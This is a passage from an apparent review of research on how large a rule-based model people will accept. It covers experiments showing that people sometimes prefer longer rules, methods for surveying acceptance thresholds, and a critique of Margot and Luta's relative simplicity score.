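Some evidence that people prefer longer rules comes from doctors. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations that gave every feature a weight and sorted the features into those for and against the diagnosis. In a 2003 study by Gamberger and Lavrač, doctors found rules more plausible when they came with "supporting factors", features that the rule didn't need but that differed between patients with and without the disease.

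Prior knowledge may explain part of this. Allahyari and Lavesson had students compare whole models. The students found larger models easier to understand for a dataset called Labor, whose subject they were expected to know, but preferred smaller models for a dataset on contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about.

### Older objections to counting

Pazzani's *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, which describes a research project that began in 1998, gives a different reason why experts reject accurate models. The models don't use the tests and intermediate conclusions that the experts have learned to trust. The evidence comes from linear models, where standard methods sometimes give a feature a weight with the wrong sign, so that a credit score might fall as income rises. Counting the terms in a model would not reveal this problem. Pazzani's group developed a method that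 avoids such signs. Its models predicted about as well as the standard ones, and people were more willing to use them.

The same seems to hold for rules. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Pazzani and others found in 2001 that experts more readily accepted rules whose conditions all pointed in the expected direction. If the bank replaced "no missed payment" with "a missed payment" in its second rule, the rule would still have three conditions, but loan officers would be less likely to accept it.

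Alex Freitas objected more generally in a 2013 review, *Comprehensible classification models*, that size measures only a model's form and ignores what the model means. Pazzani had gone further in 2000, writing that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. That was fair then, but the experiments by Huysmans and colleagues on tables, trees and rules, and the animal survey, have since provided such evidence. Pazzani also wrote that nobody had shown that size is the only thing that matters, which is still true.

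### The experiment with paired rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested their argument with workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. Across five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and paid seven cents per judgement. In the first experiment, they tested whether longer rules seem more plausible to people.

The researchers used 158 pairs of rules from learning programs. Most pairs had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell. The long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other,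 with "no preference" in the middle. A dictionary definition of "plausible" stayed on the screen.

The other three subjects were traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose subjects that participants could understand but not check from their own knowledge, so that they would have to rely on common sense.

| What the rules predict | Pairs | Judgements | Participants | Correlation between length and plausibility |
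|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 93 | 0.05 (p = 0.226) |
| Quality of life in a city | 36 | 184 | 41 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) |
| Whether a film has good ratings | 32 | 160 | 40 | −0.01 (p = 0.837) |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 84 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the more conditions one rule had than the other, the more people leaned towards it. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.37 means that in about two thirds of pairs of judgements, the judgement where the first rule had the larger advantage in length also leaned more towards that rule. With a tau of 0.20, this happens in about 60% of pairs, and with no correlation, in half.

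People therefore preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and length made no clear difference for films and traffic. None of the four results shows a preference for short rules. The traffic result is based on the most judgements and the most pairs, so any preference for short rules there is probably small.

The mushroom result is the strongest but also the easiest to doubt. It comes from only ten pairs of rules, so two or three long rules that happened to contain a persuasive condition could have produced much of the effect. The p-value also overstates how certain the result is, because the analysis treats all 250 judgements as independent, although many came from the same people and all concerned the same ten pairs.

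### The conjunction fallacy and the word "and"

One possible explanation is the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85% of participants chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and the more detailed description sounds more like Linda. In the same way, a rule with four conditions may give a fuller picture of an edible mushroom than a rule about smell alone.

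But preferring a longer rule can be reasonable. An extra condition can never make a rule cover more cases, but it may make the rule right more often about the cases it still covers. For example, it makes sense for an officer to trust "clean record and low debt, approve" more than "clean record, approve". The researchers had matched their pairs so that the longer rules mostly had no such advantage, but they didn't tell the participants. Some participants may have reasonably but wrongly assumed that the longer rules were more accurate.

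A simpler mistake is to misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. If people read rules this way, "applicants with a clean record and low debt" seems to cover everyone with a clean record plus everyone with low debt, so that each added condition widens the rule. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) cites an experiment in which about a quarter of people shaded a diagram of "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as if it meant everyone in either group.

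Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this explanation in their second experiment. They showed the mushroom and city pairs to new participants, who first had to pass a quiz with extra questions about "and". In these questions, one rule contained two conditions that could never both be true, and participants had to choose the other.

| Rules | Share who failed the quiz without the "and" questions | Share who failed with them | Correlation without them | Correlation with them |
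|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 11% | 31% | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Mushrooms | 13% | 44% | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. A rough calculation suggests that the drop for cities is too large to be chance, while the smaller drop for mushrooms could be due to chance. So misreading "and" probably explains some of the preference, though the stricter quiz may also have removed people who were careless in other ways.

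The failure rates matter for any survey about rules, because many people failed even though the instructions said that the conditions had to hold "simultaneously". Kliegr and colleagues suggest joining full statements instead of categories, because "and" is then less ambiguous. The bank could write "the applicant has a clean record, and the applicant's debt is below 20,000".

### How much evidence a rule has behind it

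Longer rules tend to fit a small group of past cases closely, so they often have a higher success rate based on fewer cases. The third experiment tested which of these numbers people pay attention to. It used the film rules and added how many films met each rule's conditions and how many of those the rule classified correctly.

In one pair, the short rule predicted that English-language films have bad ratings. It applied to 995 films and was correct for 518 of them, or 52%. The long rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010. It applied to 55 films and was correct for 29, or 53%. With only 55 films, the true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, so the difference doesn't show that the long rule is more accurate.

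When participants could see the numbers, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher success rate (a correlation of 0.24, compared with zero when they were hidden). The number of films made no significant difference. Showing success rates could therefore lead people to prefer longer rules even when the improvement is due to chance in a small sample.

To counter this bias, Kliegr and colleagues recommend replacing percentages with plain counts, such as "80 out of 100". But participants in the film experiment saw counts alongside the percentages and still paid little attention to sample size. Kliegr and colleagues also suggest showing the range in which the true success rate probably lies, which seems more promising. For a rule like the one about films from 2010, the bank could show "between 40% and 66%".

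### Relevant and familiar conditions

A longer rule is also more likely to include a condition that people find important. For example, a rule might predict that a film is good if it came out in 2001, is in English and won an Academy Award. A reader may find the award convincing and ignore the other two conditions.

In the fourth experiment, other workers rated how relevant individual features or conditions were, and the researchers compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. For mushrooms, plausibility rose with the relevance of a rule's most relevant feature (a correlation of 0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of its features (−0.11). For cities, the correlations were 0.31 for the most relevant condition and 0.29 for the average. The researchers found no effect for the traffic rules, but only six people rated the relevance of the features in those rules.

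One strong condition may thus be enough to convince people, even when the rule also contains weaker ones. However, the comparison can't separate relevance from length, because a rule that tests more features is likely to include a more relevant one, just as the highest of five dice is usually higher than the highest of two. If people liked the longer mushroom rules for some other reason, the relevance of the best feature would still have seemed to matter.

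The fifth experiment concerned familiarity. According to the *recognition heuristic*, people who recognise only one of two things tend to assume that it ranks higher. For example, many people say Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of Hong Kong, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. One rule in the study predicted the highest quality of life for places in two groups, "European Union Member Economies" and "Imperial free cities". Someone who has never heard of an imperial free city will still recognise the European Union, and may find the rule more convincing because of that.

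Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how familiar each condition was from how prominently other Wikipedia articles linked to its article. For cities and traffic, the correlations between this estimate and plausibility were between 0.01 and 0.07, and none was significant. This is weak evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because an article can be well linked even if its subject is unfamiliar to the people rating the rules. Familiarity remains a possible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it on rules.

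How well the conditions fit together may matter too. In earlier work by Paulheim, people tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged to the same topic. They would accept that a city has a high quality of life if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers. An equally long rule seemed less plausible when the second condition concerned the number of airlines founded there. Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a learning program that favours conditions with related meanings and loses little accuracy. A designer can therefore make rules more convincing without changing their length.

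### Biases that favour more conditions or more rules

Kliegr and colleagues reviewed twenty biases and related effects from psychology and considered how each might affect people who read rules. Several would make extra conditions look better than they are:

- *Information bias* is the tendency to want more information even when it can't change the decision. In one experiment, people judged a medical test worth doing although no result would have changed the treatment. Users who choose the settings of a learning program might ask for more and longer rules for the same reason.
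- *Averaging* means judging a combination by the average of its parts. If three independent conditions each have a probability of 0.8, all three hold with a probability of 0.51, against 0.64 for two of them. Someone who averages gets 0.8 both times and sees no cost in the third condition.
- *Unit bias* leads people to give each item the same weight. A reader may count five conditions as five equally good reasons, even if one of them does nearly all the work.

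Other biases may lead people to prefer more rules. People find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, so the repetition in many overlapping rules may make a model seem more credible. Poor alternatives can also make a good option look better. In one shopping experiment, 43% of people chose a Panasonic microwave over a cheaper brand. When researchers added a more expensive Panasonic that was a worse deal, 60% chose the original one. Similarly, a few weak rules might make a strong rule beside them look better.

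But some effects can make people like longer rules less. Weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, as when mock jurors who heard slightly incriminating evidence became less sure of a suspect's guilt. Adding a weak condition to a strong rule could make the rule less convincing in the same way. People also avoid options with unknown elements, and a longer rule is more likely to contain a term they don't know.

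Some of the biases in the review favor longer rules and others favor shorter ones, so they could explain almost any result after the fact but can't predict whether a given reader will prefer six conditions or three. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that they linked the biases to rules mostly from their own experience in machine learning, and call for experiments to test those links.

### Why this doesn't justify large models

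Fürnkranz and colleagues studied single rules in all five of their experiments, and Kliegr and colleagues also chose to study single rules instead of whole models. An extra condition in one rule takes only a few seconds to read. Adding one to every rule adds 3 conditions to the bank's present policy, but it would add 50 to a policy of 50 rules. Officers could find each longer rule more convincing and still refuse to work with the whole set.

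The participants also never had to apply the rules, so they didn't spend the extra time that people in other experiments needed with larger models. They couldn't check whether a rule was true either, whereas an experienced loan officer might notice at once that a condition is useless.

Kliegr and colleagues write that people who find a rule plausible may in many cases have misunderstood it. For example, someone who reads "and" as "or" may like a long rule because they think it approves more applicants than it does.

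This creates a problem for a survey that asks officers how large a model they would accept. Suppose the bank adds "has a telephone number" to rule 2, and every applicant has one. The condition changes no decision, but some officers might prefer the new version because it looks more thorough. If they then accept a larger model, their threshold has risen for a bad reason. Other officers may want an extra condition for a good reason, such as knowing from experience that it predicts missed payments, but they would give the same answer to the survey.

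Deliberately including a few useless conditions would help tell the two apart, since nobody has a good reason to prefer them. The survey should also test whether people understand "and", and give them a stake in choosing well. Kliegr and colleagues cite a study in which a cash reward for the right answer cut the share of participants who committed the conjunction fallacy from 58% to 33%, although another study found that rewards helped only when the problem was simple enough.

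If people prefer longer rules, a refusal could also mean that a model is too simple. The doctors who rejected rules for being too short had a minimum acceptable length as well as a maximum. An officer might likewise refuse a policy with one rule as too crude, accept any with three to eight rules, and refuse one with twenty. If researchers began a survey with the smallest model and stopped at the first refusal, they would wrongly conclude that this officer accepts no model.

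## Estimating the largest rule set people will accept

In 2020, Margot and Luta suggested a survey to find the largest rule set people would use, but nobody appears to have published one. Later papers that build on their work measure the model instead, using scores that a program can calculate without asking readers anything. *SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) extends Margot and Luta's interpretability score by adding the complexity of the rules, and proposes a second score based on how stable, compact and complex a rule set is.

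*On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model's Interpretability* (Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues, 2024) lets the person who decides whether to use the model set the limits. Its example is a decision tree that rates a machine part's wear on a five-level scale from vibration recordings. The decision maker chooses the smallest share of the recordings at a given level that a rule must identify, and the largest share of errors it may make. One rule for the most worn parts identifies only 18 of 1,560 such recordings, about 1%, so anyone who requires 5% would discard it. The minimum share also indirectly caps the number of rules. If rules don't overlap and each must identify at least 5% of the recordings at its level, there can be at most 20 rules per level. But a decision maker who chooses 5% may still find 20 rules too many.

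Any estimate of the largest acceptable rule set is an inference from studies of related questions. To measure it properly, researchers could ask people how many rules they would accept, show them models of different sizes, calculate a limit from the time available, or observe what people choose when a simpler model earns them less money.

### Asking for a number

The easiest method is to ask each loan officer, "What is the largest number of rules you would be willing to use?" An officer who has only worked with three rules may have little idea what using 20 would be like. Many officers will probably give a round number. An example in the question could also influence them, since explaining rule sets with a five-rule policy may make five seem like the normal size.

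A survey's answer format can also produce limits that respondents don't have. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, used a slider to ask 275 people, mostly undergraduates, how much payment they would need to do each of 14 tasks. About 17% gave the same answer for every task, mostly because they never moved the slider. They may have found the tasks equally easy or not bothered to answer. If a survey about rule sets used a slider that started at ten, people who left it there would seem to have a limit of ten rules.

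### The acceptance curve

Suppose ten officers give limits of 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 50 rules. Each number is that officer's *acceptance threshold*, the largest model the officer is willing to use. The *acceptance curve* shows what share of people accept a model of each size:

- Share who accept n rules = number of people with a threshold of n or more ÷ number of people

| Number of rules | Officers who accept | Share |
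|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10 | 100% |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 90% |
| 6 or 7 | 7 | 70% |
| 8 | 6 | 60% |
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11 to 15 | 3 | 30% |
| 16 to 20 | 2 | 20% |
| 21 to 50 | 1 | 10% |

The mean of the ten thresholds is 13.3, the median is 9, and the largest size that at least 80% of the officers accept is 5. A researcher could report any of these as "the threshold", but the choice matters to the bank because seven of the ten officers would refuse a policy with 13 rules, five would refuse 9, and only one would refuse 5.

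The mean depends heavily on the officer who said 50. The mean is the sum of the shares for every size from 1 to 50, and sizes above 20, which only that officer accepts, contribute 3 of the 13.3. If that officer had said 500, the mean would rise to 58.3, but the other two figures would not change.

A bank that wants all its officers to use the same policy should look for a size that a large majority accept. The 80% threshold is still a choice, since a bank that required 95% acceptance would be limited to three rules. If the bank can offer both a short and a long version, it needs the whole acceptance curve to see how many officers would use each.

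Ten people are also too few to estimate the curve. If seven out of ten accept a policy of seven rules, the true share who would accept it could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%, which is just narrow enough to conclude that fewer than 80% would accept seven rules.

### Showing models of increasing size

Researchers could instead show officers real policies with 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 rules and ask whether they would use each one. Officers can then judge a policy they have in front of them, but the answers are less precise, because someone who accepts 12 rules and refuses 20 could have a threshold anywhere from 12 to 19.

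Showing the policies in order of size can distort the answers in either direction. Some officers may keep agreeing out of habit because each policy is only somewhat longer than the last. Others may refuse early because they assume the researchers expect a refusal at some point. Practice makes the later policies easier to read, but officers also get tired. The range of sizes also affects the answers, since 20 rules may look extreme at the end of this series but moderate in one that goes up to 100.

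Showing each officer only one policy, chosen at random, avoids these problems. The share of officers who accept a policy of a given size is one point on the acceptance curve. This design doesn't measure any officer's personal threshold, and it takes more people, since testing five sizes with 100 officers each requires 500 officers. The curve may rise before it falls if some officers reject a one-rule policy as too crude.

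With either design, officers may refuse a policy because of its content rather than its length. A longer policy usually leads to some different decisions, so an officer may reject a twelve-rule policy only because they disagree with the twelfth rule. Researchers could reduce this problem by preparing several policies of each size.

### Calculating a limit from the time available

If each additional line takes a reader a known amount of time, a designer can calculate how many lines fit into the time available:

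- Largest number of lines = (time available − time needed regardless of size) ÷ time per line

*Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* (2025) reports that clinicians interviewed about a risk calculator called the VOCAL-Penn score preferred tools that need few inputs and give a result in under a minute. One said that a calculator becomes "incredibly useful" if it takes less than a minute with the patient in the room and doesn't require converting units.

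Suppose a doctor has that minute for a printed rule list and spends 30 seconds of it looking up the patient's details and writing down the answer. The other 30 seconds are enough for 25 lines at 1.2 seconds per line, Lage and colleagues' estimate for their clinical version, but only 9 lines at 3.3 seconds, the same group's estimate from earlier experiments. If the doctor also wants to know what would have changed the answer, which took about 21 seconds longer in the later experiments, the limit falls to 7 lines at the faster rate or 2 at the slower one.

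The estimated limit for one minute therefore ranges from 2 to 25 lines, and the 30 seconds of fixed time is a guess. The upper figure is also far above the ten lines people read in those experiments. Because the calculation uses average speeds, a large share of doctors would need more than a minute for a model of the calculated size.

Even with better figures, this method would estimate how many lines people have time to read, which may be more than they are willing to read. The estimate could also be too low for someone who needs only part of the model. The interviewed clinicians were talking about a calculator that does the arithmetic for them, so they spend most of their minute typing in the patient's details. Their time limit therefore restricts the number of features much more than the number of rules.

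### What people pay to avoid complexity

The amount of money people will give up for a simpler task shows how much they dislike the harder one. In Oprea's experiment, participants followed procedures for typing letters, such as typing x until the computer showed b and then switching to y. The computer showed 20 random letters, one at a time, and participants earned money only if all 20 of their own letters were correct.

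After trying all 14 procedures once, participants stated the minimum payment they would accept to do each one again instead of typing the same letter 20 times for $2. The computer would draw a payment for the harder procedure at random, between $2 and $6. If that payment was at least as high as the participant's stated minimum, the participant did the harder procedure and received the full payment. Otherwise, the participant did the typing task for $2.

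This arrangement rewards honest answers. Suppose someone would do the harder task for $3 but asks for $4. If the computer draws $3.50, they get the simple task and $2, although they would have preferred the harder task and $3.50. If they ask for too little, they can end up doing the harder task for less than they would willingly accept.

The table shows five of the procedures and how much more than $2 participants asked for.

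| Procedure | Average extra payment | Median extra payment | Share who made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| x until b appears, then y to the end | $0.69 | $0.30 | 1% |
| x until b, y until a, then start again | $1.00 | $1.00 | 8% |
| x until the third b, y until a, then start again | $1.23 | $1.00 | 7% |
| x until a, y until b, x until b, y until a, then start again | $1.73 | $1.80 | 16% |
| x until b, y until a, x until b, y until a, then start again | $1.79 | $1.85 | 9% |

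The last procedure requires the same typing as the second, because it describes the same cycle twice. Participants still asked for 79 cents more on average. They responded to the length of the instructions and did not shorten them in their heads. Officers may similarly refuse a policy with many redundant rules but accept a tidier version that makes the same decisions. A threshold measured with carefully written models might therefore be too high for models taken directly from a learning program.

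Oprea described each procedure by its number of *states*, the separate stages at which a participant has to know what to type and what to watch for. An extra state added about 24 cents to the amount people asked for. Among otherwise comparable procedures, a third state added 29 cents and a fourth added 18 cents. If people had a natural limit in this range, we would expect the fourth state to add more than the third.

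People also disliked procedures they could carry out accurately. Half of the participants made at most one mistake across all 14 procedures, yet they still asked for an average of $0.48 extra for the easiest procedure and $1.33 for the hardest. They may have wanted some of this money to cover the risk of a future mistake, but the result suggests that the largest rule set people will accept is smaller than the largest they can use.

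The payments also show that acceptance depends on what people get in return. At least half of the participants would accept 2 of the 14 procedures for an extra 50 cents, 7 for an extra dollar, and all 14 for an extra two dollars. Participants also differed widely. Just under 10% asked for nothing extra for any procedure, and the standard deviation of participants' average demands was 91 cents.

Participants carried out procedures rather than using predictive models, and they had to remember their place while reacting to 20 letters. An officer with a printed policy can deal with each application separately. A state isn't equivalent to a rule, so the amounts can't be converted into a maximum number of rules. But a bank could use the same method, for example by offering officers a bonus to work with a 12-rule policy instead of a 3-rule one and recording how large the bonus has to be before they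 accept.

### When people choose too much complexity

Gill and Qiao (2026) offered people a more direct choice in *Choosing Complexity*. In November 2025, 307 students at Purdue University chose between an easier and a harder procedure from Oprea's experiment, then carried out the one they had chosen. They did this twice, with a different pair of procedures each time. To succeed, they had to type 20 correct letters within 60 seconds, and failure always paid $1.

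The researchers had earlier run pilot sessions with 103 people, who did all four procedures without being able to choose.

| Procedure | Payment for success | Success rate without a choice | Share who chose it | Success rate among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, easier | $5.00 | 98% | 47% | 98% |
| First pair, harder | $9.00 | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| Second pair, easier | $6.50 | 76% | 51% | 53% |
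| Second pair, harder | $11.00 | 43% | 49% | 56% |

At the pilot success rates, both options in a pair paid almost the same on average. In the first pair, the easier procedure paid $4.92 and the harder one $5.12. The better choice therefore depended on the student's own ability. The harder procedure there was better for anyone whose chance of success with it was more than half their chance with the easier one.

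In the second pair, students who chose the harder procedure succeeded slightly more often than those who chose the easier one, although that procedure had been much harder in the pilot sessions. This is probably because more capable students tended to choose it. Similarly, more capable bank officers might be more willing to accept a 20-rule policy, so if they make fewer mistakes than officers who insist on five rules, this doesn't show that 20 rules are easier to use.

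Before choosing, the students took an 11-question reasoning test and guessed how many questions they had answered correctly. Gill and Qiao defined overconfidence as the guess minus the score. Students with higher scores chose the harder procedure more often, and among students with the same score, the more overconfident ones did too. A student who guessed two points too high was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the harder procedure than one with the same score who guessed two points too low.

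The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each student's chance of success with both procedures. In about 75% of decisions, students chose the option with the higher expected payment. In the rest, they chose the harder procedure when the easier one would have paid more on average. By this estimate, about half of all choices of the harder procedure were mistakes.

These mistakes cost students fairly little, since the option they chose was worth 91% of the better one on average. Overconfidence wasn't significantly linked to how much students lost or how often they chose wrongly, so the experiment doesn't show that it caused the mistakes. Some students may also have enjoyed the challenge enough to accept a lower expected payment.

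Students in Oprea's experiment wanted extra money for harder procedures, while many of Gill and Qiao's students chose them too readily. The payments probably explain much of this difference. In each pair that Gill and Qiao offered, the harder procedure paid at least $4 more for success. Oprea's participants, who had no time limit, had asked for only about 60 cents more to do it. A large reward can outweigh people's dislike of complexity even when they are likely to fail.

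A survey with generous rewards could therefore produce thresholds that are too high, especially among overconfident people. Gill and Qiao recommend showing people past success rates and letting them try a task when little is at stake. Before giving a final answer, an officer could apply the 20-rule policy to several old applications and count their mistakes.

### Why existing studies can't locate the limit

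The experiments that varied size most carefully stopped at ten lines for the alien models and 11 leaves for the animal trees. Even at 11 leaves, the trees' average rating did not reach "difficult". Wang's quiz, the layout experiment by Yuan and colleagues and the Naples ranking used larger models, but their participants were not asked whether they would refuse a model because of its size.

Testing a restricted range of rule-set sizes affects some summaries more than others. Suppose researchers showed the ten invented officers only policies of up to ten rules. Five officers would accept all of them, and if the researchers recorded their thresholds as ten, the mean would fall from 13.3 to 7.8. The median would still be 9, and the largest size that at least 80% accept would still be 5.

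A survey with small models can be useful if enough people refuse some of them. If everyone accepts every model, the survey shows only that each person's limit is at least the largest size tested. A good survey should therefore include a size that almost everyone refuses, perhaps 100 rules, even if no designer would propose such a model.

### Practice, stakes and accuracy

People's thresholds can change with practice. Oprea had some participants repeat one of the two hardest procedures ten times, and by the end they needed only about two thirds of the original time. Among the 42 participants who had made almost no mistakes at the start, the extra payment they wanted fell by 48 cents, as much as if two states had been removed from the procedure.

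Little of this carried over to even slightly different procedures. When Oprea changed the letters but kept the structure, these participants asked for only 25 cents less than they had originally, and they lost almost all of their gain in speed. An officer who has used the bank's policy for a month may therefore accept a few more rules in it but still refuse an unfamiliar policy of the same length. Thresholds from a survey of officers on their first day with a model will probably be too low for regular users.

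Whether people accept a model also depends on what happens if it is wrong. A systematic review, *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, describes a 1998 survey by Graham about rules that help emergency doctors decide when a patient needs a scan. In the survey, 90% of doctors disagreed that such rules take too long to apply, but 52% would use only a rule that never misses an injury. These doctors cared more about missed injuries than about length, although the survey provides little evidence about much longer rules. In another survey in the review, half of the doctors said they would adopt a rule for head injuries if colleagues used it and were happy with it.

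High stakes could raise or lower the number of rules people will accept. A doctor might welcome three more rules that catch a rare injury, or refuse them because a mistake in applying a long list could harm a patient. Researchers should therefore describe the decision and its consequences before asking people how many rules they would accept.

Surveys should also describe what the larger model gains. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that clinicians keep extra rules in a checklist when even a modest gain in accuracy matters for patients. A survey that mentions only size gives people no reason to accept the extra work, so it will probably underestimate how many rules they would accept.

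A bank could ask its officers to choose between a 5-rule policy that is right for 80 of 100 applicants and a 12-rule policy that is right for 84. Repeating the question with other rule counts and accuracy gains would give a separate acceptance curve for each gain. Half of the officers might accept 12 rules for four more correct decisions, but far fewer officers might accept them for one more.

However, those accuracy figures assume that officers apply the rules correctly. Suppose they make no mistakes with the short policy but misapply the long one to 7 in 100 applicants, reaching the opposite decision, and that these mistakes are equally likely whether the policy is right or wrong. Their decisions with the long policy would then be right only about 79% of the time, slightly less often than with the short one.

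## Turning an acceptance threshold into a simplicity score

A bank that knows how many rules its officers will accept still has to choose between models that differ in accuracy and size. A program that compares hundreds of candidate models needs a formula to make that choice. Margot and Luta suggested using their survey to develop one. They had already built a score that combines three qualities of a rule-based model, including simplicity, but they could calculate simplicity only by comparing models with each other.

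### Three qualities and their average

*Predictivity* compares a model's errors with those of a crude baseline. For a yes-or-no decision, the baseline always gives the most common answer.

- Predictivity = 1 − (the model's errors ÷ the baseline's errors)

If approving everyone would be wrong for 30 of 100 applicants and the model is wrong for 12, its predictivity is 1 − 12/30 = 0.6.

*Stability* is high if the learning program finds the same rules in different data. Margot and Luta split the training cases into two random halves and learn a rule set from each.

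- Stability = 2 × the number of rules that appear in both sets ÷ the total number of rules in the two sets

Two sets of ten rules with nine in common have a stability of 18/20 = 0.9. Exact cut-offs rarely match, so the researchers first divide each feature's values into groups and treat two cut-offs as equal if they fall into the same group. "Debt below 19,800" and "debt below 20,100" would then usually count as the same condition.

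*Simplicity* depends on total rule length.

- Simplicity = the smallest total rule length among the compared models ÷ the model's own total rule length

The smallest model scores 1, and a model twice as long scores 0.5. The overall interpretability score is a weighted average of the three qualities. Margot and Luta used equal weights and report that weights based on how much each quality varied gave very similar results.

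They tried the score on six datasets where the task is to predict a number. The table shows their averages for one of these, on computer processor performance. The last column is a rough recalculation from the published averages, leaving out the Covering Algorithm method.

| Method | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Overall | Overall without Covering Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
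| Node Harvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | – |
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

SIRUS came first here even though its predictions were the worst of the five methods, and it also came first on the other five datasets. Its two highest overall scores, 0.76 and 0.74, came from datasets where its predictivity was only 0.30 and 0.24. Some of its advantage in simplicity comes from the settings, because Margot and Luta set SIRUS to ten rules and allowed RuleFit up to 2,000. They present the results as an illustration of the score and say they did not aim to rank the methods.

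They also compared three methods on three classification datasets. They call RIPPER the most interpretable, but in their table CART scores highest on two of the datasets (0.71 against 0.59, and 0.79 against 0.53), and RIPPER scores highest only on the third (0.77 against 0.63).

### How a third model can reverse the ranking

The last column of the table shows a weakness of the simplicity score. Node Harvest beats the regression tree when all five methods are compared, but loses to it when the Covering Algorithm is removed, even though neither model has changed.

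An example with invented numbers shows why. Model A has a predictivity of 0.6, a stability of 0.9 and a total rule length of 12. Model B has a predictivity of 0.9, the same stability and a total rule length of 30. Model A is smaller, so its simplicity is 1, and model B's is 12/30 = 0.4.

- Model A: (0.6 + 0.9 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83
- Model B: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.73

Now someone adds model C, which has a total rule length of 3. Model A's simplicity falls to 3/12 = 0.25 and model B's to 3/30 = 0.1.

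- Model A: (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58
- Model B: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.63

Model A loses 0.75 of its simplicity and model B only 0.3, so B now ranks above A because it predicts better. Any third model with a total rule length below 6 would reverse their order. Model C would do so even with a predictivity of 0, meaning it predicts no better than the baseline, and with a stability of 0.9 it would tie with B for first place.

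Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score has meaning only within a particular comparison. To score a single model, they would need a simplicity threshold, which their survey would supply.

The newer scores by Murali Krishnan and Hougen are also relative. Both rescale the number of rules so that the smallest model in the comparison scores 1 and the largest scores 0. If only two models are compared, one with 10 rules and one with 100, the model with 100 rules scores 0. Adding a third model with 8,500 rules raises that score to 0.99.

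This happened in their experiments, which included a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees. On tasks with numerical predictions, the forest had 8,000 to 9,000 rules, and their own method averaged 0.93 to 0.94 for understandability, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 on classification tasks. They attribute the difference to the forest, which did worse on every component of the score when predicting numbers.

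The understandability score also gives equal weight to the average number of conditions per rule, a measure on which the forest did well in classification tasks. With about two conditions per rule, the forest scored 0.49 on the election data, compared with 0.25 for a single decision tree, although few readers would find a forest easier to understand than one tree.

### Scoring against a fixed threshold

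A fixed threshold makes a model's score independent of the other models in the comparison. Margot and Luta don't give a formula, but a simple one would be:

- Simplicity = T ÷ total rule length, or 1 if the model is no longer than T

T is the largest total rule length that people accept. If T is 12, model A scores 0.83 overall and model B scores 0.73, and adding model C changes neither score. If T is 30, A and B both get the maximum simplicity score, and B has the higher overall score, 0.93 to 0.83.

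The ranking now depends on the survey and on how researchers summarise it. For example, the ten invented officers gave limits ranging from 3 to 50 rules, which the researchers first have to convert into conditions. The table assumes two conditions per rule, the average in the bank's rule set.

| Summary of the officers' limits | Rules | T | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest size that at least 80% accept | 5 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
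| Median | 9 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 26.6 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Model B ranks first when T is based on the mean, mainly because one officer would accept 50 rules. The conversion from rules to conditions also matters, because the ranking changes at a T of 21. With three conditions per rule, the median would give a T of 27, and B would rank first there too.

The formula also behaves strangely when T is very low. If T is below 6, model B wins again, because both models are so far above the limit that neither gets much credit for simplicity. The officers with the least patience for long models would then get the longer one.

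The bank could use the acceptance curve itself as the simplicity score, which avoids having to choose a single summary. At two conditions per rule, model A has 6 rules, which 70% of the officers accept, and model B has 15, which 30% accept. The overall scores are then 0.73 and 0.70. The simplicity score now measures the share of officers who would accept the model, but a good average can still hide a serious problem. Here, model B scores nearly as high as model A although seven of the ten officers would refuse to use it.

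### A cut-off or a gradual penalty

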